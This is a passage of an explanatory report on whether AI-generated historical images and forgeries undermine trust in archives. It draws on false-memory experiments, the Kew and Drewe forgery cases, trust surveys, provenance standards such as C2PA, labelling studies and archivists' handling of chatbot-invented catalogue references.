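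Some people may have partly believed the unconvincing fakes. In a pilot study, 5 of 32 volunteers couldn't recall what the note said. People who noticed the missing wheel might also have assumed that a careless editor had spoiled a picture of a real protest. Nash suggests two other explanations. Any picture of protesters can make the idea of a protest feel familiar, and people may mistake that feeling for a memory. The picture may also remind people of images of unrest at other events, which they then attach to this one.

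The effects were also narrow. The groups differed significantly on only 8 of the 28 questions in the three experiments. They differed in all three only on the number of protesters, whom the fakes had shown directly. When the results were combined, the fakes had no clear effect on people's opinion of the wedding or their wish to attend a similar event.

### AI edits and false memories

Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic Human Memories*, tested the same idea with AI tools. They showed 200 American adults 24 photographs for two minutes, then had them play Pac-Man for another two. Each person then saw the set again in one of four versions: unchanged, with AI edits to half of the pictures, as short AI-generated videos, or as AI-generated videos of the edited pictures. The edits were small, such as an added military vehicle or a different expression on a bride's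 face. Afterward, everyone answered questions about the original photographs. The table covers the 12 photographs that the researchers edited in some versions.

| Version in the second viewing | Remembered wrongly | Unsure | Remembered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged photographs | 18.9% | 15.0% | 66.2% |
| AI videos of unchanged photographs | 23.7% | 18.2% | 58.2% |
| AI-edited photographs | 31.4% | 14.7% | 53.9% |
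| AI videos of edited photographs | 38.7% | 17.5% | 43.8% |

The AI-edited photographs led to 1.67 times as many false memories as the unchanged ones, and the videos made from edited photographs led to 2.05 times as many. The share of "unsure" answers did not differ significantly between the groups. By contrast, the deceptive cuts of the fake Obama video left more people unsure but did not deceive more of them, perhaps because an insult from Obama invites more suspicion than a change in a bride's expression.

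The researchers told all participants that the second set consisted of "filtered" versions, and they labelled the pictures as enhanced. Participants still formed false memories. The warning and labels may have reduced these, but every group saw a label, so there was no unlabelled group for comparison.

Participants also rated statements of distrust such as "The official media provides false information". The researchers tested whether sceptical people form fewer false memories and found no significant relationship. Because participants gave these ratings after seeing the pictures, comparing the groups' ratings could also show whether the edited pictures had made people more distrustful. But with 50 people in each group, this comparison could reliably detect only effects of about 0.56 s.d. or larger, several times the size of most effects on trust found in the news experiments.

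### Why a changed belief differs from lost trust

In all these experiments, a fake shifted people's beliefs towards what it showed. That can happen only if people give pictures some weight, whether they mean to or not. UNESCO fears that they will stop giving weight to genuine ones.

The two problems would have opposite effects on answers to the torch relay question. Suppose someone would estimate 5 protesters per thousand without seeing a photograph. If the doctored photograph raises this to 35, the person has relied too much on a picture. Someone who had lost all trust in photographs would still answer 5 after seeing the fake, and also after seeing a genuine photograph of a large protest. To measure lost trust with this method, researchers would have to measure how much a genuine photograph changes people's beliefs, and whether it changes them less after they have seen fakes. Nash's experiments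 had no group without a photograph, so they can't show how much weight people gave the genuine one.

False beliefs could still lead to doubt later. Someone who wrongly believes that angry protesters lined the route may see a genuine photograph of a cheering crowd and suspect that somebody chose or altered it to flatter the organisers. Similarly, an invented picture of well-fed prisoners could make a genuine picture of starving ones look exaggerated. Researchers could test this by repeating Nash's experiment and, a week later, asking all participants whether an unaltered photograph of the same event is authentic.

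Researchers did not ask people in these studies, or in the experiments on deepfakes and warnings described earlier, how much they trusted archives, historians or genuine historical photographs after seeing the fakes. However, archives have had to deal with fakes in their own collections.

### Forgeries in the National Archives

In three books published between 2000 and 2005, the British author Martin Allen made startling claims about the Second World War, including that British agents had murdered the SS leader Heinrich Himmler on Churchill's orders. Allen cited files in the National Archives at Kew, and anyone who looked them up found the documents there. His references were therefore harder to dismiss than those that chatbots invent.

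According to the National Archives' *Investigation into Forged Documents discovered amongst Authentic Public Records*, a historian of the war wrote to the archive in October 2004 to question the documents, but a limited examination was inconclusive. In June 2005 Ben Fenton, a journalist at the *Daily Telegraph*, also raised doubts. His newspaper paid a private laboratory to test five of the documents, and all five were forgeries. Government laboratories then tested 24 more that Allen had cited and found that they were also forged. The archive judged another six to be likely forgeries because their format, dating and style resembled those of the forged documents.

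The forger made many mistakes. Lewis reports in *Writer based books on forged national archive files* that the 29 proven forgeries came from only four typewriters, although they were supposedly by many different authors. Someone had added letterheads with a laser printer and traced signatures in pencil before inking them. Some of the wording was conspicuously modern. Officials concluded that somebody had planted the documents between 2000 and 2005. Police interviewed Allen, who was believed to be the only reader to have ordered all the files. He denied involvement, and prosecutors decided against a trial, partly because of his poor health.

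In 2007 the archive moved the forgeries from their files to a separate series, where each entry lists the file the forgery was taken from. It also published the records of its investigation. Historians can therefore still examine the evidence behind Allen's claims, but are no longer likely to think it is genuine. The archive also introduced patrols in the reading rooms and installed cameras.

The catalogue lists more than 27 million records, so the 35 known or likely forgeries amount to fewer than one per 770,000 entries. That rate is far below the 0.1% in the earlier example of feed and archive, but it counts only forgeries that somebody found. The National Archives also reported that, as far as it could establish, nobody had encountered a forgery there before 2005. Part of its evidence is that the index to an official history ending in 1958 doesn't mention any, but the index would also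 omit forgeries that nobody had noticed.

An archive's overall record is also a poor guide to a particular document. Forgers have no reason to fake a routine memo about office furniture, so readers have more reason to suspect a unique document that supports a sensational claim. Comparing such a document with other sources helps. Fenton pointed out that the claims in the forged documents "don't have any support elsewhere".

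In the Daily Herald's report of the case, Fenton also worried about "the poisoning of the well", meaning the damage to the archive's credibility. The archive was certainly less reliable while the forgeries were in its files, but none of these accounts measures whether the public trusted it less afterwards. Publicity may well have lowered trust just when the archive had become more reliable.

### John Drewe's false provenance records

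A spokesperson for the National Archives told Lewis that the forgeries were "a one-off case, both nationally and internationally". But years earlier John Drewe had planted false records in at least three other London institutions: the Tate gallery, the Institute of Contemporary Arts and the National Art Library. From the mid-1980s Drewe sold paintings by an accomplice, John Myatt, as works by Alberto Giacometti, Ben Nicholson and other modern artists, and he forged histories for the paintings because they were not very good.

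*Art libraries as a source of false provenance* (Houghton, 2003) explains Drewe's method. Houghton was head of the library and archive at the Tate gallery, one of the institutions Drewe deceived. Drewe would ask an archive for a photocopy of a dealer's headed paper, paste a false bill of sale onto it and copy the result, so that the copy carried the archive's stamp. Later he began to alter the collections. At the Tate, a photograph of a fake Giacometti ended up in an album of works handled by a London gallery. At the Tate's library and the Victoria and Albert Museum's (V&A) National Art Library, he replaced old exhibition catalogues with forged ones that listed Myatt's paintings. He also gave the Tate's archive £20,000 to speed up its cataloguing, which improved his standing and made more papers available for him to use.

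Buyers and experts trusted the records more than their own judgment of the paintings. Houghton mentions a Nicholson specialist who correctly doubted one painting but decided he must be mistaken when he saw the paperwork. He would have done better to trust the archive a little less, as would the dealers who accepted photocopies without asking to see the originals.

Checks of the documents' provenance exposed the fraud. When dealers asked the Tate's archivist to confirm that their copies came from its collection, she could not find the originals. She first suspected misfiling or theft, then that the originals had never existed. Her superiors did not act on her reports because she could not connect the forgeries to Drewe. The National Art Library had a second copy of one of the catalogues. According to the V&A's *From Artifice to Artefact* (2016), the genuine copy lists one Giacometti and has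 no pictures, while Drewe's lists three and illustrates one of them.

A court sent Drewe to prison in 1999, and The Independent reported that the Tate and the V&A had tightened their procedures. The V&A kept the forged catalogues and identifies them as forgeries in its own catalogue. When an artist asked to borrow some for an exhibition, the conservators decided to leave the rust Drewe had put on the staples, as well as the fingerprint powder and labels from the police investigation, because these were now part of the objects' history.

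Neither forger needed AI. AI could have helped the forger at Kew avoid modern wording and factual errors, but not laser-printed letterheads or pencil marks under the signatures. A record that exists only as a digital file has no paper or ink to test, so an archive would rely more on knowing who had held the file and whether anyone had changed it.

Drewe's scheme ran for about a decade, and the documents at Kew may have been in the files for up to five years before a laboratory tested them. During that time the archives' records had become less reliable, but the public had no reason to trust them less. High trust in surveys therefore doesn't establish that the collections are free of forgeries.

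### Surveys of trust in museums and historians

Since 1983, the market research company Ipsos has asked people in Britain whether they trust various professions to tell the truth. In its *Veracity Index 2025* (2025), 79% of 1,022 adults trusted museum curators and the same share trusted historians, while 26% trusted journalists and 6% social media influencers. People evidently can distrust what they see online and still trust those who look after historical sources.

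Trust in curators was 4 points lower than in 2024. With two samples of about 1,000 people, that fall is only just larger than chance would produce. Trust also fell more widely, in 20 of the 25 professions with figures for both years, and by an average of 3.2 points across all 25. The largest falls were for the police, local councillors and the clergy, whom people are unlikely to associate with AI pictures.

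Over a longer period, the size of the fall depends on the starting year. The Museums Association's *Museum curators among the most trusted professions poll finds* (2020) put the share of people who trusted curators at 82%, and Collins's *Museum curators among most trusted profs* (2021) put it at 86% a year later. Trust in curators has therefore fallen by 3 points since 2020 or by 7 since 2021. Ipsos published no 2024 figure for historians alongside the 2025 one, so a recent change cannot be calculated for them.

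Young people trust curators and historians less than baby boomers do. Among Generation Z, roughly those born from 1996 onwards, 72% trusted curators, compared with 84% of baby boomers, and 74% trusted historians, compared with 83%. This fits the idea that people who see more fakes online come to doubt historical institutions. But Generation Z trusted scientists more than baby boomers did, 84% to 74%, so its members are not simply more suspicious of experts.

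*Tracking Trust in Museums*, a series from the American Alliance of Museums, shows a rise in trust. National samples of about 1,200 to 2,100 adults rated the trustworthiness of several sources of information from 0 to 10.

| Source | May 2021 | January 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Museums | 6.4 | 7.2 | 7.3 |
| Researchers and scientists | 6.1 | 6.8 | 6.9 |
| National news organisations | 4.8 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
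| US government | 4.5 | 4.9 | 4.5 |
| Social media | 3.8 | 4.5 | 4.4 |

The alliance represents museums and has an interest in the result, but the survey asked these questions first, before people knew it was about museums. Trust also rose for social media and nearly everything else on the list, so the rise for museums doesn't show that AI has made people value them more. The cause is probably something general, such as the end of the pandemic. The table also has a gap of more than three years, during which trust could have risen and then fallen.

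Trust in museums has fallen slightly in Britain and risen in the United States since generative AI spread. Neither survey series can rule out a small effect of AI. If 80% of people trust curators and everyone's trust falls by 0.05 standard deviations, the share drops by about 1.4 percentage points, too little to distinguish from chance in a sample of 1,000. The survey questions are also about museums and professions rather than archives or particular records. Someone who trusts curators to tell the truth may still think a curator's photograph is fake when they see it on Facebook.

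Museums could also lose trust through their own use of AI. NEMO's *US survey explores museum visitors attitudes towards AI* reports that respondents' concerns about AI in museums included the accuracy of generated information. A general survey would not distinguish a fall in trust for this reason from one caused by fakes on social media.

### An experiment on trust in historical sources

To test the fourth link directly, researchers could have people look at a short feed of 20 historical pictures every day for four weeks. Chance would assign each person to one of four groups:

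- **Genuine images only:** all 20 pictures are real photographs.
- **Plausible fakes:** AI-made pictures of similar subjects replace four of the photographs.
- **Obvious fakes:** the same four pictures appear with visible errors, as in Nash's royal wedding experiments.
- **Warning only:** all 20 pictures are real, but a notice explains that AI-made historical pictures are common online.

Nobody in the last group sees a fake, so any extra doubt in that group comes from the warning. Nearly everybody in the obvious-fakes group should reject the fakes, so that group tests whether people who aren't fooled still lose trust. Vaccari and Chadwick's experiment could not test this.

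Everyone would rate their trust in the feed and in a named archive before the first feed, after the last one and again three months later. After each rating, they would judge a new set of photographs, most of them genuine. Half of the genuine ones would appear with the archive's name and catalogue entry. A few new AI-made pictures would let the researchers distinguish discernment from general doubt. The trust ratings should come first, because being asked to judge pictures can itself make people suspicious.

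The researchers should also measure reliance, for example by asking a factual question about one of the events and recording whether people open the archive's entry, ask a chatbot or answer without checking. In the Munich experiment, stated trust and behaviour moved in opposite directions, and the same could happen with an archive.

Different results, relative to the group that saw only genuine images, would support different conclusions:

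| Trust in the feed | Trust in the archive | Belief in genuine photographs | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls | Unchanged | Falls only without a catalogue entry | Doubt stays in the feed |
| Falls | Falls | Falls with and without an entry | Doubt reaches archives, as UNESCO fears |
| Falls | Rises | Falls only without an entry | People turn to archives as a safer source |
| Unchanged | Unchanged | Falls with and without an entry | People doubt photographs but not institutions |

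The number of people needed in each group depends on the smallest effect worth detecting:

n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d²

Here d is the effect in standard deviations. The 1.96 sets a 5% risk of finding an effect when there is none, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting an effect of size d. The 2 is needed because both averages being compared are uncertain. For an effect of 0.1 s.d., the formula gives 2 × 7.84 ÷ 0.01, or 1,568 people per group. For 0.05 s.d. it gives 6,272, because halving the effect quadruples the number of people needed.

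The larger sample would be better. The AI quiz lowered trust in the *Süddeutsche Zeitung* by only 0.06 s.d., and its effect on trust in an archive unrelated to the feed could easily be smaller. A large sample would also make a null result informative. With 6,272 people per group, an estimated difference of zero would have a 95% confidence interval of about −0.035 to +0.035 s.d. With 1,568 per group, the interval would be twice as wide and would not rule out an effect as large as the one on the newspaper.

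These numbers apply to the people who complete the last survey. If 30% drop out over the months, the researchers would have to recruit 8,960 people per group, or 35,840 in all, to end with 6,272 in each. Adjusting for each person's trust before the experiment would reduce the number needed, by roughly half if earlier and later answers correlate at 0.7. The researchers should also measure trust in the archive on a fine scale, such as 0 to 100, because almost all the readers in the Munich follow-up gave their newspaper the top score.

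The delayed follow-up raises an ethical problem. To measure lasting doubt, the researchers would have to wait three months before telling people which pictures were fake, and Nash's results suggest that a fake can affect beliefs even when people know it is fake. Pictures of invented Holocaust victims would therefore be unsuitable. Fake pictures of market days and school classes would do much less harm, but a study using them could not show whether people react the same way to pictures from Auschwitz.

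## Keeping genuine records believable

Archivists have to answer doubts about their records now. Suppose a county archive posts a photograph of a flood in March 1947, and a commenter calls it AI-made because a man in a boat seems to have six fingers. The archivist can trace the photograph's history and publish it. That may settle whether the photograph is genuine, but it may not persuade the commenter. There is little research on whether publishing a record's history changes doubters' minds.

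### Answering a challenge to a photograph

The archivist should begin with the accession record, the entry an archive makes when it receives an item, which usually gives the date, the donor and a short description. If the entry for the flood photograph dates from 1962, AI can't have made the item it describes. But an entry such as "box of local views" doesn't show that this photograph was in the box. Someone could have added it later, as forgers did with documents at Kew and the Tate. So the archivist also needs the original print or negative. An accession number on the back connects the print to the entry, and a conservator can check whether the paper fits the date.

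The next step is to compare the original with the posted file. The sixth finger might be part of an oar, or software might have added it when the archive sharpened the scan, in which case the commenter has noticed a real fault. FADGI's *TCR4CAP* (2026), draft guidance from a group of American federal agencies and cultural institutions, calls a scan "AI-assisted" if AI only corrected its colour or exposure, "AI-modified" if AI replaced or reconstructed part of the picture, and "AI-generated" if AI produced all or most of it. An archive that has posted an AI-modified scan should say so and post an unretouched one.

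Early published copies provide separate evidence. If the picture appears in a newspaper from 1947 or a local history from 1985, AI can't have invented the scene, even if the accession record is missing. A copy held by another library is best, because a forger like John Drewe can tamper with the archive's own copy.

Old copies can also reveal manipulation that has nothing to do with AI. National Geographic describes a picture of Stalin with the Soviet official Nikolai Yezhov that was reprinted three years later without Yezhov, who had fallen out of favour. A print of the later version would be genuinely old but misleading, like Appert's montages. The archivist should therefore claim only what the evidence supports. It may show that the flood photograph dates from before AI without showing that the photograph depicts the flood accurately. *Content Authenticity and Provenance in the Age of Artificial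 Intelligence* (Murray and Sternfeld, 2026) likewise separates a source's authenticity from the truth of its content, and leaves the question of truth to researchers.

The archivist can then write down the chain of custody, a list of everyone who has held the item and what they did with it. For the flood photograph, the list might show that a local photographer took it in 1947, her son gave it to the archive in 1962, and staff scanned it in 2011. If nobody knows where the print was before 1962, the list should include that gap.

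A gap matters more for a photograph that began as a digital file, because someone could alter it with AI in a few minutes. Archives protect such files with checksums, short codes that a program calculates from a file's contents. If the code still matches the one from the day the file arrived, the file has almost certainly not changed since, though it could have been changed before then.

All this helps only if people can see it, so the archive can publish the accession entry, a scan of the back of the print and the earliest printed copy beside the image, and link to them in its reply. FADGI recommends making clear which claims an institution has validated, which it only asserts and which lack support. For example, the archivist may have compared the scan with the print, may have only the donor's word for the date, and may not know who the man in the boat is. Printing the catalogue number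 on the image's border also helps, because people who repost a picture often leave out the caption.

These steps make authenticity checkable, but researchers don't seem to have tested whether they preserve trust. The closest evidence is the British experiment by Adena and colleagues, reported in a University of Warwick working paper. Some participants saw a genuine news photograph with the photographer's and agency's credit, and others saw it without. Afterwards, 47.2% of those who saw no credit said the photograph was AI-generated, compared with 42.9% of those who saw the credit. A rough calculation from the group sizes gives a 95% confidence interval for the credit's effect from a drop of 9 points to a rise of 1 point, so the credit may have had no effect. Participants had to answer yes or no, so many were probably guessing. A link to an accession record and a scan of the print might persuade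 more people than a credit in small type, but only if they open the link.

Finally, the archivist should record each challenge: the date, the platform, the item, the commenter's reason and the result of the check. The archive should also count the photographs it posts, so that it can calculate the rate of challenges. If it receives six challenges to 300 photographs one year and twelve to 600 the next, the number has doubled but the rate is still 2%. Such records would help settle a disagreement among specialists about whether the public has begun to doubt archives' collections. In February 2026 Murray and Sternfeld wrote that public scepticism about digital content "has not yet encroached upon heritage repositories". Six months later the FADGI draft, to which Murray also contributed, described users viewing collections with increasing doubt, but neither document gives figures.

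### Why an AI detector can't settle the matter

The commenter may reply with an AI detector's result. Suppose a collection contains 100,000 genuine photographs and 100 fakes, and the detector wrongly flags 2% of the genuine ones and catches 90% of the fakes.

| | Flagged as AI | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine photographs | 2,000 | 98,000 | 100,000 |
| Fakes | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Total | 2,090 | 98,010 | 100,100 |

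Of the 2,090 flagged photographs, 2,000 are genuine, so a flagged photograph has a 95.7% chance of being genuine. The collection contains a thousand times as many genuine photographs as fakes, so the detector's small error rate produces more false alarms than there are fakes. In the earlier example of a social media feed, where 20% of pictures are fake, about 92% of the flagged pictures would be fake. A fact-checker should therefore be much more worried by a flag from this detector than an archivist should.

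A favourable result is hardly more useful to the archive. It raises the chance that a photograph is genuine only from 99.90% to 99.99%. A determined critic can also try another detector. If ten detectors each wrongly flag 2% of genuine photographs, and their errors are independent, a genuine photograph has an 18% chance of being flagged by at least one of them.

The error rate of real detectors also varies with the kind of picture. Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025), in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, note that detectors still perform poorly on altered pictures and on pictures from generators absent from their training data. A sharpened scan of a damaged print may differ greatly from the photographs used to train the detector. A detector can also be right that a copy has been altered when the original is genuine, as with the colour version of the Fen Ditton school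 photograph.

Detectors can still help staff decide what to check by hand. Checking the 2,090 flagged photographs at 15 minutes each would take about 520 hours, compared with about 25,000 hours for the whole collection, and would find up to 90 of the 100 fakes. But a detector's score doesn't establish authenticity, and there is little reason to expect it to preserve trust.

### Signed provenance data

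A different approach is to attach the history of a file to the file itself. The best-known standard for this comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry body. The signed records are called Content Credentials, although people often use the two names interchangeably, as IPTC's *C2PA FAQs* point out. They work as follows:

1. A camera, program or publisher writes a record of what happened to the file, when, and with which tools.
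2. Software calculates a cryptographic hash of the content. This is a checksum designed so that nobody can feasibly make a different file with the same code. Changing a single pixel changes the hash.
3. The publisher signs the record and the hash with a secret digital key. A certificate links the key to the publisher's name.
4. A reader's software recalculates the hash, checks the signature and looks up whether the certificate comes from a trusted issuer.

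If every check succeeds, the reader can be confident that the holder of that key signed this file and this record, and that nobody has changed either since. The record could still be false, because a publisher can sign a false statement. Someone who steals a key can also sign fakes that pass every check until the issuer cancels the certificate. *New Community of Practice for Exploring Content Provenance and Authenticity* (Potter, Brador and Murray, 2025) introduced a Library of Congress group on C2PA, and a reader commented that attackers can bypass the standard's safeguards and that simpler methods exist. The reply was that C2PA is only one option and that the group would also document others.

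Credentials are also easily lost. A screenshot doesn't copy them, and many platforms remove them when compressing uploads. Murray and Sternfeld observe that provenance data often stays accurate inside an archive but disappears once copies circulate, which is when people most need it. FADGI advises that missing credentials indicate missing provenance, not necessarily fake content. If people learn to treat credentials as the sign of a genuine picture, they may start to doubt the far larger number of genuine pictures that have none.

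Most historical photographs have no digital signature from when they were taken, because cameras could not yet produce one. An archive can sign a scan it makes in 2026 of a 1947 photograph, but the signature covers only the scan and the archive's statement about it. Tracing the photograph back to 1947 still depends on the print, the accession record and the early copies. If the National Archives had signed scans of the forged Himmler documents before anyone exposed them, every signature would have been valid. Potter and colleagues list provenance for files made without C2PA as a question their group had not yet answered.

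Signing scans of old photographs is still useful. If an altered copy circulates, anyone can compare it with the signed scan to see which version the archive published. This would help with AI-coloured photographs and altered portraits.

Technology companies have adopted the standard faster than archives have. Google's Pixel 10 phones, some Sony cameras and several Adobe programs support it. Google and OpenAI announced further commitments in May 2026, according to Sternfeld's keynote *Preserving Trust in AI Knowledge Ecosystems* (Encoding the Past, 2026). C2PA announced in July that TikTok had joined its steering committee.

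Archives and libraries are mostly still planning and testing. The Library of Congress group has met since January 2025. Starling Lab, a partnership between Stanford University and the USC Shoah Foundation, uses C2PA in its work to preserve digital records, which began with the foundation's 56,000 testimonies of Holocaust survivors. The FADGI guidance was still a draft for public comment in August 2026. It presents C2PA as one option and suggests that institutions that don't need outside verification could extend PREMIS, the standard many archives already use to record what happens to their files.

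*2025 Content Credentials Progress Report* (Zellner, Sluzenski and Warner, 2025) describes the work involved at Northwestern University's libraries. By December 2025 the team had made mock-ups and chosen the information users would see, including the title, date, creator and a permanent link to the catalogue, which anyone who found a stray copy could follow back to the full record. They had not yet tested signing, and nobody on campus had ever generated the kind of certificate they planned to use. They were wary of Adobe's influence over the standard but thought the standard's wide adoption outweighed that concern.

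Archives can also protect digital files by storing hashes of them in a ledger shared by several institutions, as the National Archives and its partners did in ARCHANGEL, a British trial that ran from 2017 to 2019. Someone who secretly replaced a file at one institution would also have to change the ledger at the others. Such a ledger could expose a digital version of Drewe's catalogue swaps, but every participant needs staff and equipment to maintain it. Detailed provenance data can also endanger people, for instance by revealing who filmed an atrocity and where, so archives may have to withhold some of it.

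Signed data can show where a copy came from if the data survives and somebody checks it. Researchers have apparently not tested whether signed data makes people trust an archive's photographs more.

### What labels on AI content do

Platforms can label fakes instead of authenticating genuine items. *Labeling AI-generated media online* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments run at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology with 7,579 Americans. Each participant saw one social media post with a misleading AI-generated image, with or without a label, and later rated how much they believed the post's claim.

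Labels lowered belief by 0.21 standard deviations in one experiment and 0.25 in the other. In the first, the plain label "AI-generated" lowered belief less (0.14) than "manipulated" did (0.27). In the second, a label that called the image both AI-generated and potentially misleading lowered belief by 0.34. The plain "AI-generated" label did not significantly change how willing people were to share or like the post.

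These results show that labels can weaken false claims, but every image in the experiments was both AI-made and misleading, so Wittenberg and colleagues could not test how labels affect genuine pictures. They worry that if platforms label only some AI images, people will take the unlabelled ones for authentic. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) summarises research on false-news warnings that gives this concern some support. In that research, items without a warning gained credibility when others had one, even if researchers explained the labelling policy to participants.

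Höltervennhoff and colleagues tested the question more directly by asking 1,354 people to rate true and false claims illustrated with human-made or AI-generated images. The labels again reduced belief in false claims with AI images, but they also reduced belief in true claims with labelled AI images and increased belief in false claims with human-made images. People seem to have used the label as a shortcut for judging the claim, although it indicates only how the image was made.

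When a platform labels some fakes, viewers can reasonably trust unlabelled pictures somewhat more. Suppose that, in the feed with 20% fakes, the platform labels no genuine pictures and labels 52% of the fakes, the share Possin found Meta had labelled among AI images. For a viewer who can't recognise fakes by eye, an unlabelled picture then has an 89.3% chance of being genuine, up from 80%. If the platform labels only 16% of the fakes, as Possin found for videos, the chance is 82.6%. Viewers who assume that the platform labels every fake would be too confident, because even with 52% labelled, more than one in ten unlabelled pictures would be fake.

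A genuine historical photograph without a label may therefore gain some credibility, but so does an unlabelled picture of an invented prisoner. Labels may also reduce trust in genuine photographs if platforms apply them by mistake. Facebook and TikTok, for example, use C2PA data to identify AI content, so they might label a genuine photograph as AI if an archivist repaired a scratch with a generative tool. Höltervennhoff and colleagues cite research in which maliciously applied misinformation labels made authentic content less credible.

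Labels can also cast doubt on whatever surrounds the labelled item. In the experiment by Adena and colleagues, one participant who saw a labelled AI image concluded that the whole article was probably AI-generated too, though it was a real article from a reputable outlet. But many people don't notice or remember labels. Only 51.6% of those who saw the labelled AI image later said it was AI-generated, while 47.2% said the same of the unlabelled genuine photograph.

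People who thought the picture was AI-generated rated the outlet lower and were about 10 percentage points less likely to want its newsletter, even when the photograph was authentic. This could mean that a false suspicion about one picture damages trust in its publisher, as the memorials fear. But the researchers did not randomly assign these beliefs, and people who already thought poorly of the outlet may have been readier to suspect AI. A further analysis, which used the randomly assigned label on the AI image to separate cause from effect, suggested that the belief does lower ratings of the outlet, but it could not establish an effect on demand for the newsletter. This analysis assumes that the label affected ratings only by changing what people believed about the image.

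Archives face the same problem when they label their own use of AI. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) found that a representative sample of British adults considered an article less accurate when it was labelled AI-generated. Marking a catalogue entry simply as "AI" might lead readers to distrust the document it describes. A precise note, such as "AI transcribed this letter and an archivist checked the text", should limit the doubt to the transcription, though this also needs testing. Research has shown that labels reduce belief in fakes, but not that they preserve trust in genuine records.

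### Rules for documentaries

Documentaries can show AI-made material to viewers who expect genuine footage. In 2023 a group of producers founded the Archival Producers Alliance and published an open letter about undisclosed AI in their industry. The critic Alissa Wilkinson's column in the Oman Observer, *Can you believe the documentary you're watching?*, lists some of their examples, including artificial historical voices, invented newspaper articles and historical objects that never existed.

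In guidelines published in 2024, the alliance asks film-makers to tell audiences about any use of AI, including the repair of a damaged photograph. For enhanced or generated material, it recommends a notice on the screen and not only in the credits, because people cut films into clips and post them elsewhere. Someone who finds a clip may take it for archive footage.

An on-screen notice survives a screenshot or a compressed upload, unlike C2PA data. To protect a short clip, it would have to stay visible throughout the AI scene, and somebody could still crop it out. The rules are voluntary, and Wilkinson points out that streaming services' demand for quick productions makes AI footage tempting.

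The rules can make it easier to tell AI scenes from archive footage, and may keep some fakes from circulating as historical sources. There is no direct evidence yet that the rules preserve viewers' trust. The labelling experiments suggest that viewers may doubt genuine scenes in a film with many notices, and may trust unmarked scenes too much if the film-maker leaves some notices out. Clear captions giving the archive's name and item number for genuine footage would at least let viewers check it.

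### Answering requests for records that don't exist

An archivist may have to tell a user that a chatbot invented a catalogue number. The user may hear this as a refusal, so the archivist should explain how staff searched. The archivist can ask where the reference came from, check whether the number fits the archive's system, and list the catalogues and boxes searched. "We found no match in these three catalogues" is also more accurate than "this document does not exist", because archives have uncatalogued material.

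The ICRC directs users to its online catalogue, its archivists, and published scholarly works that cite its records accurately. A historian's footnote is particularly useful because the user can check the reference without relying on the archive's word. Archivists can also suggest genuine records on the same subject. As with challenged photographs, a log of invented references would show whether the problem is growing and which chatbots produce them.

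Chatbots might invent fewer references if they searched the catalogue directly. Developers can arrange this with the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting language models to databases. Sternfeld tried it with the catalogue of the Rijksmuseum in Amsterdam and reported, in a keynote that Encoding the Past published, that the chatbot returned correct catalogue data. But a request for pictures with tulips returned 14 works, while the museum's own search found 616. When Sternfeld asked for a lesson plan, the chatbot added an exaggerated account of the Dutch tulip craze. Historians have rejected that account, but a user could check the catalogue data and still believe it.

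No one has yet tested whether the notices or the connected catalogues affect trust. An archive could run a simple trial with people who ask about an invented reference, randomly giving each person either a short refusal or an account of the search with links to genuine records. It could then ask whether they believed the answer and record whether they used the catalogue afterwards.
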